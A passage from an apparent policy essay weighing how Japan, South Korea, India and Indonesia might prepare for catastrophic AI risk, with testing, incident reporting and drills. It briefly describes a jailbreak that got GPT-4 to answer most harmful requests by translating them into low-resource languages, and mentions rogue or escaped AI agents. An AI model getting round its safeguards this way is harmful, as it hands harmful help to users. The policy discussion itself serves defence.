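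Making safeguards work in more languages can also reduce catastrophic risk. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Newer models may resist this better, but anyone with translation software can get around a safeguard that works only in English. An Indonesian project to test models in Javanese could therefore help people in other countries too.

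But giving a risk low priority requires comparing it with other priorities. The Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low in 2025 had done that. ASEAN's declaration on small businesses makes no such comparison, though nobody would expect it to. If a government's security and health plans also leave out catastrophic AI risk, the omission more likely reflects a lack of awareness than a decision to rank the risk low.

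Indonesia could also reduce the risk by more than one part in a million if it acted with the rest of ASEAN. ASEAN has more than 660 million people, many of them users of frontier models, and its members could jointly require companies to provide incident reports as a condition of doing business there. If joint action reduced the risk by one part in a thousand, it would save an expected 28,000 lives in Indonesia alone. Nobody knows how large the reduction would be, and companies might ignore a weakly enforced request. But the disagreement about priorities depends largely on the size of that reduction, and a person can be fully aware of catastrophic risk while thinking the reduction would be very small.

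It is also unclear whether officials are following public opinion. Indonesians were more worried than Americans about an escaped AI defence system in Ipsos' 2025 poll, although the Indonesian sample wasn't representative.

The case for spending most of the budget on access, jobs and fraud is strong, but it is a much weaker reason to spend nothing on severe hazards, because some precautions are cheap and help with both. For example, a bank that fixes its software to keep out fraudsters also becomes harder for a rogue AI agent to break into.

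### What to do in Tokyo, Seoul, New Delhi and Jakarta

The explanations suggest different ways for a ministry or safety organisation to spend its next year.

| City | If hosting labs drives concern | If networks and diplomacy do | If being affected does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Don't expect domestic labs to raise the alarm; secure access to foreign models | Use the planned AI summit to agree on joint testing | Run AI attack drills with power companies, banks and hospitals |
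| Seoul | Add loss-of-control tests to the national model programme now | Work with other institutes between summits | Prepare to enforce incident reporting by foreign developers |
| New Delhi | Attach safety tests to public support for domestic models | Send institute staff to work with British or Japanese testers | Test payment and identity systems against AI agents |
| Jakarta | Track the labs' progress, but expect little domestic pressure | Help the ASEAN network to design a course on severe risks | Get direct warnings from labs and set up a team to act on them |

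An organisation that wants to raise concern would also choose its audience according to where concern comes from. If it comes from labs, the organisation should talk to engineers in South Korea's national programme. If officials learn it from their counterparts, it should arrange exchanges between institutes. If it comes mostly from experience of incidents, the organisation should document them in local languages and help ministries rehearse their response to the next one.

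If governments become concerned about catastrophic AI risk only after hosting frontier labs or suffering harm, the main danger is that they will act too late. South Korean officials might not worry until a domestic model is already hard to control, and Indonesian officials might not until after an attack. Governments can avoid this by deciding in advance what would trigger action. For example, Japan could commit its AI Safety Institute to testing any model that shows a jump in hacking ability like that of Mythos.

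Given Japan's experience in 2026, drills and outside testing look like the better choice for its government. The hosting explanation deserves more weight in South Korea, because a few tests would cost little compared with the chips the government is already providing, and would be useful even if the models never reached the frontier. India has large public systems to protect whichever explanation is right.

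Indonesia has the fewest specialists to spare, so it should probably start by setting up a way to receive warnings from the labs. It could give them a contact point staffed by someone who knows which ministry to call, which would be better than the public tip line that OpenAI used in Australia.
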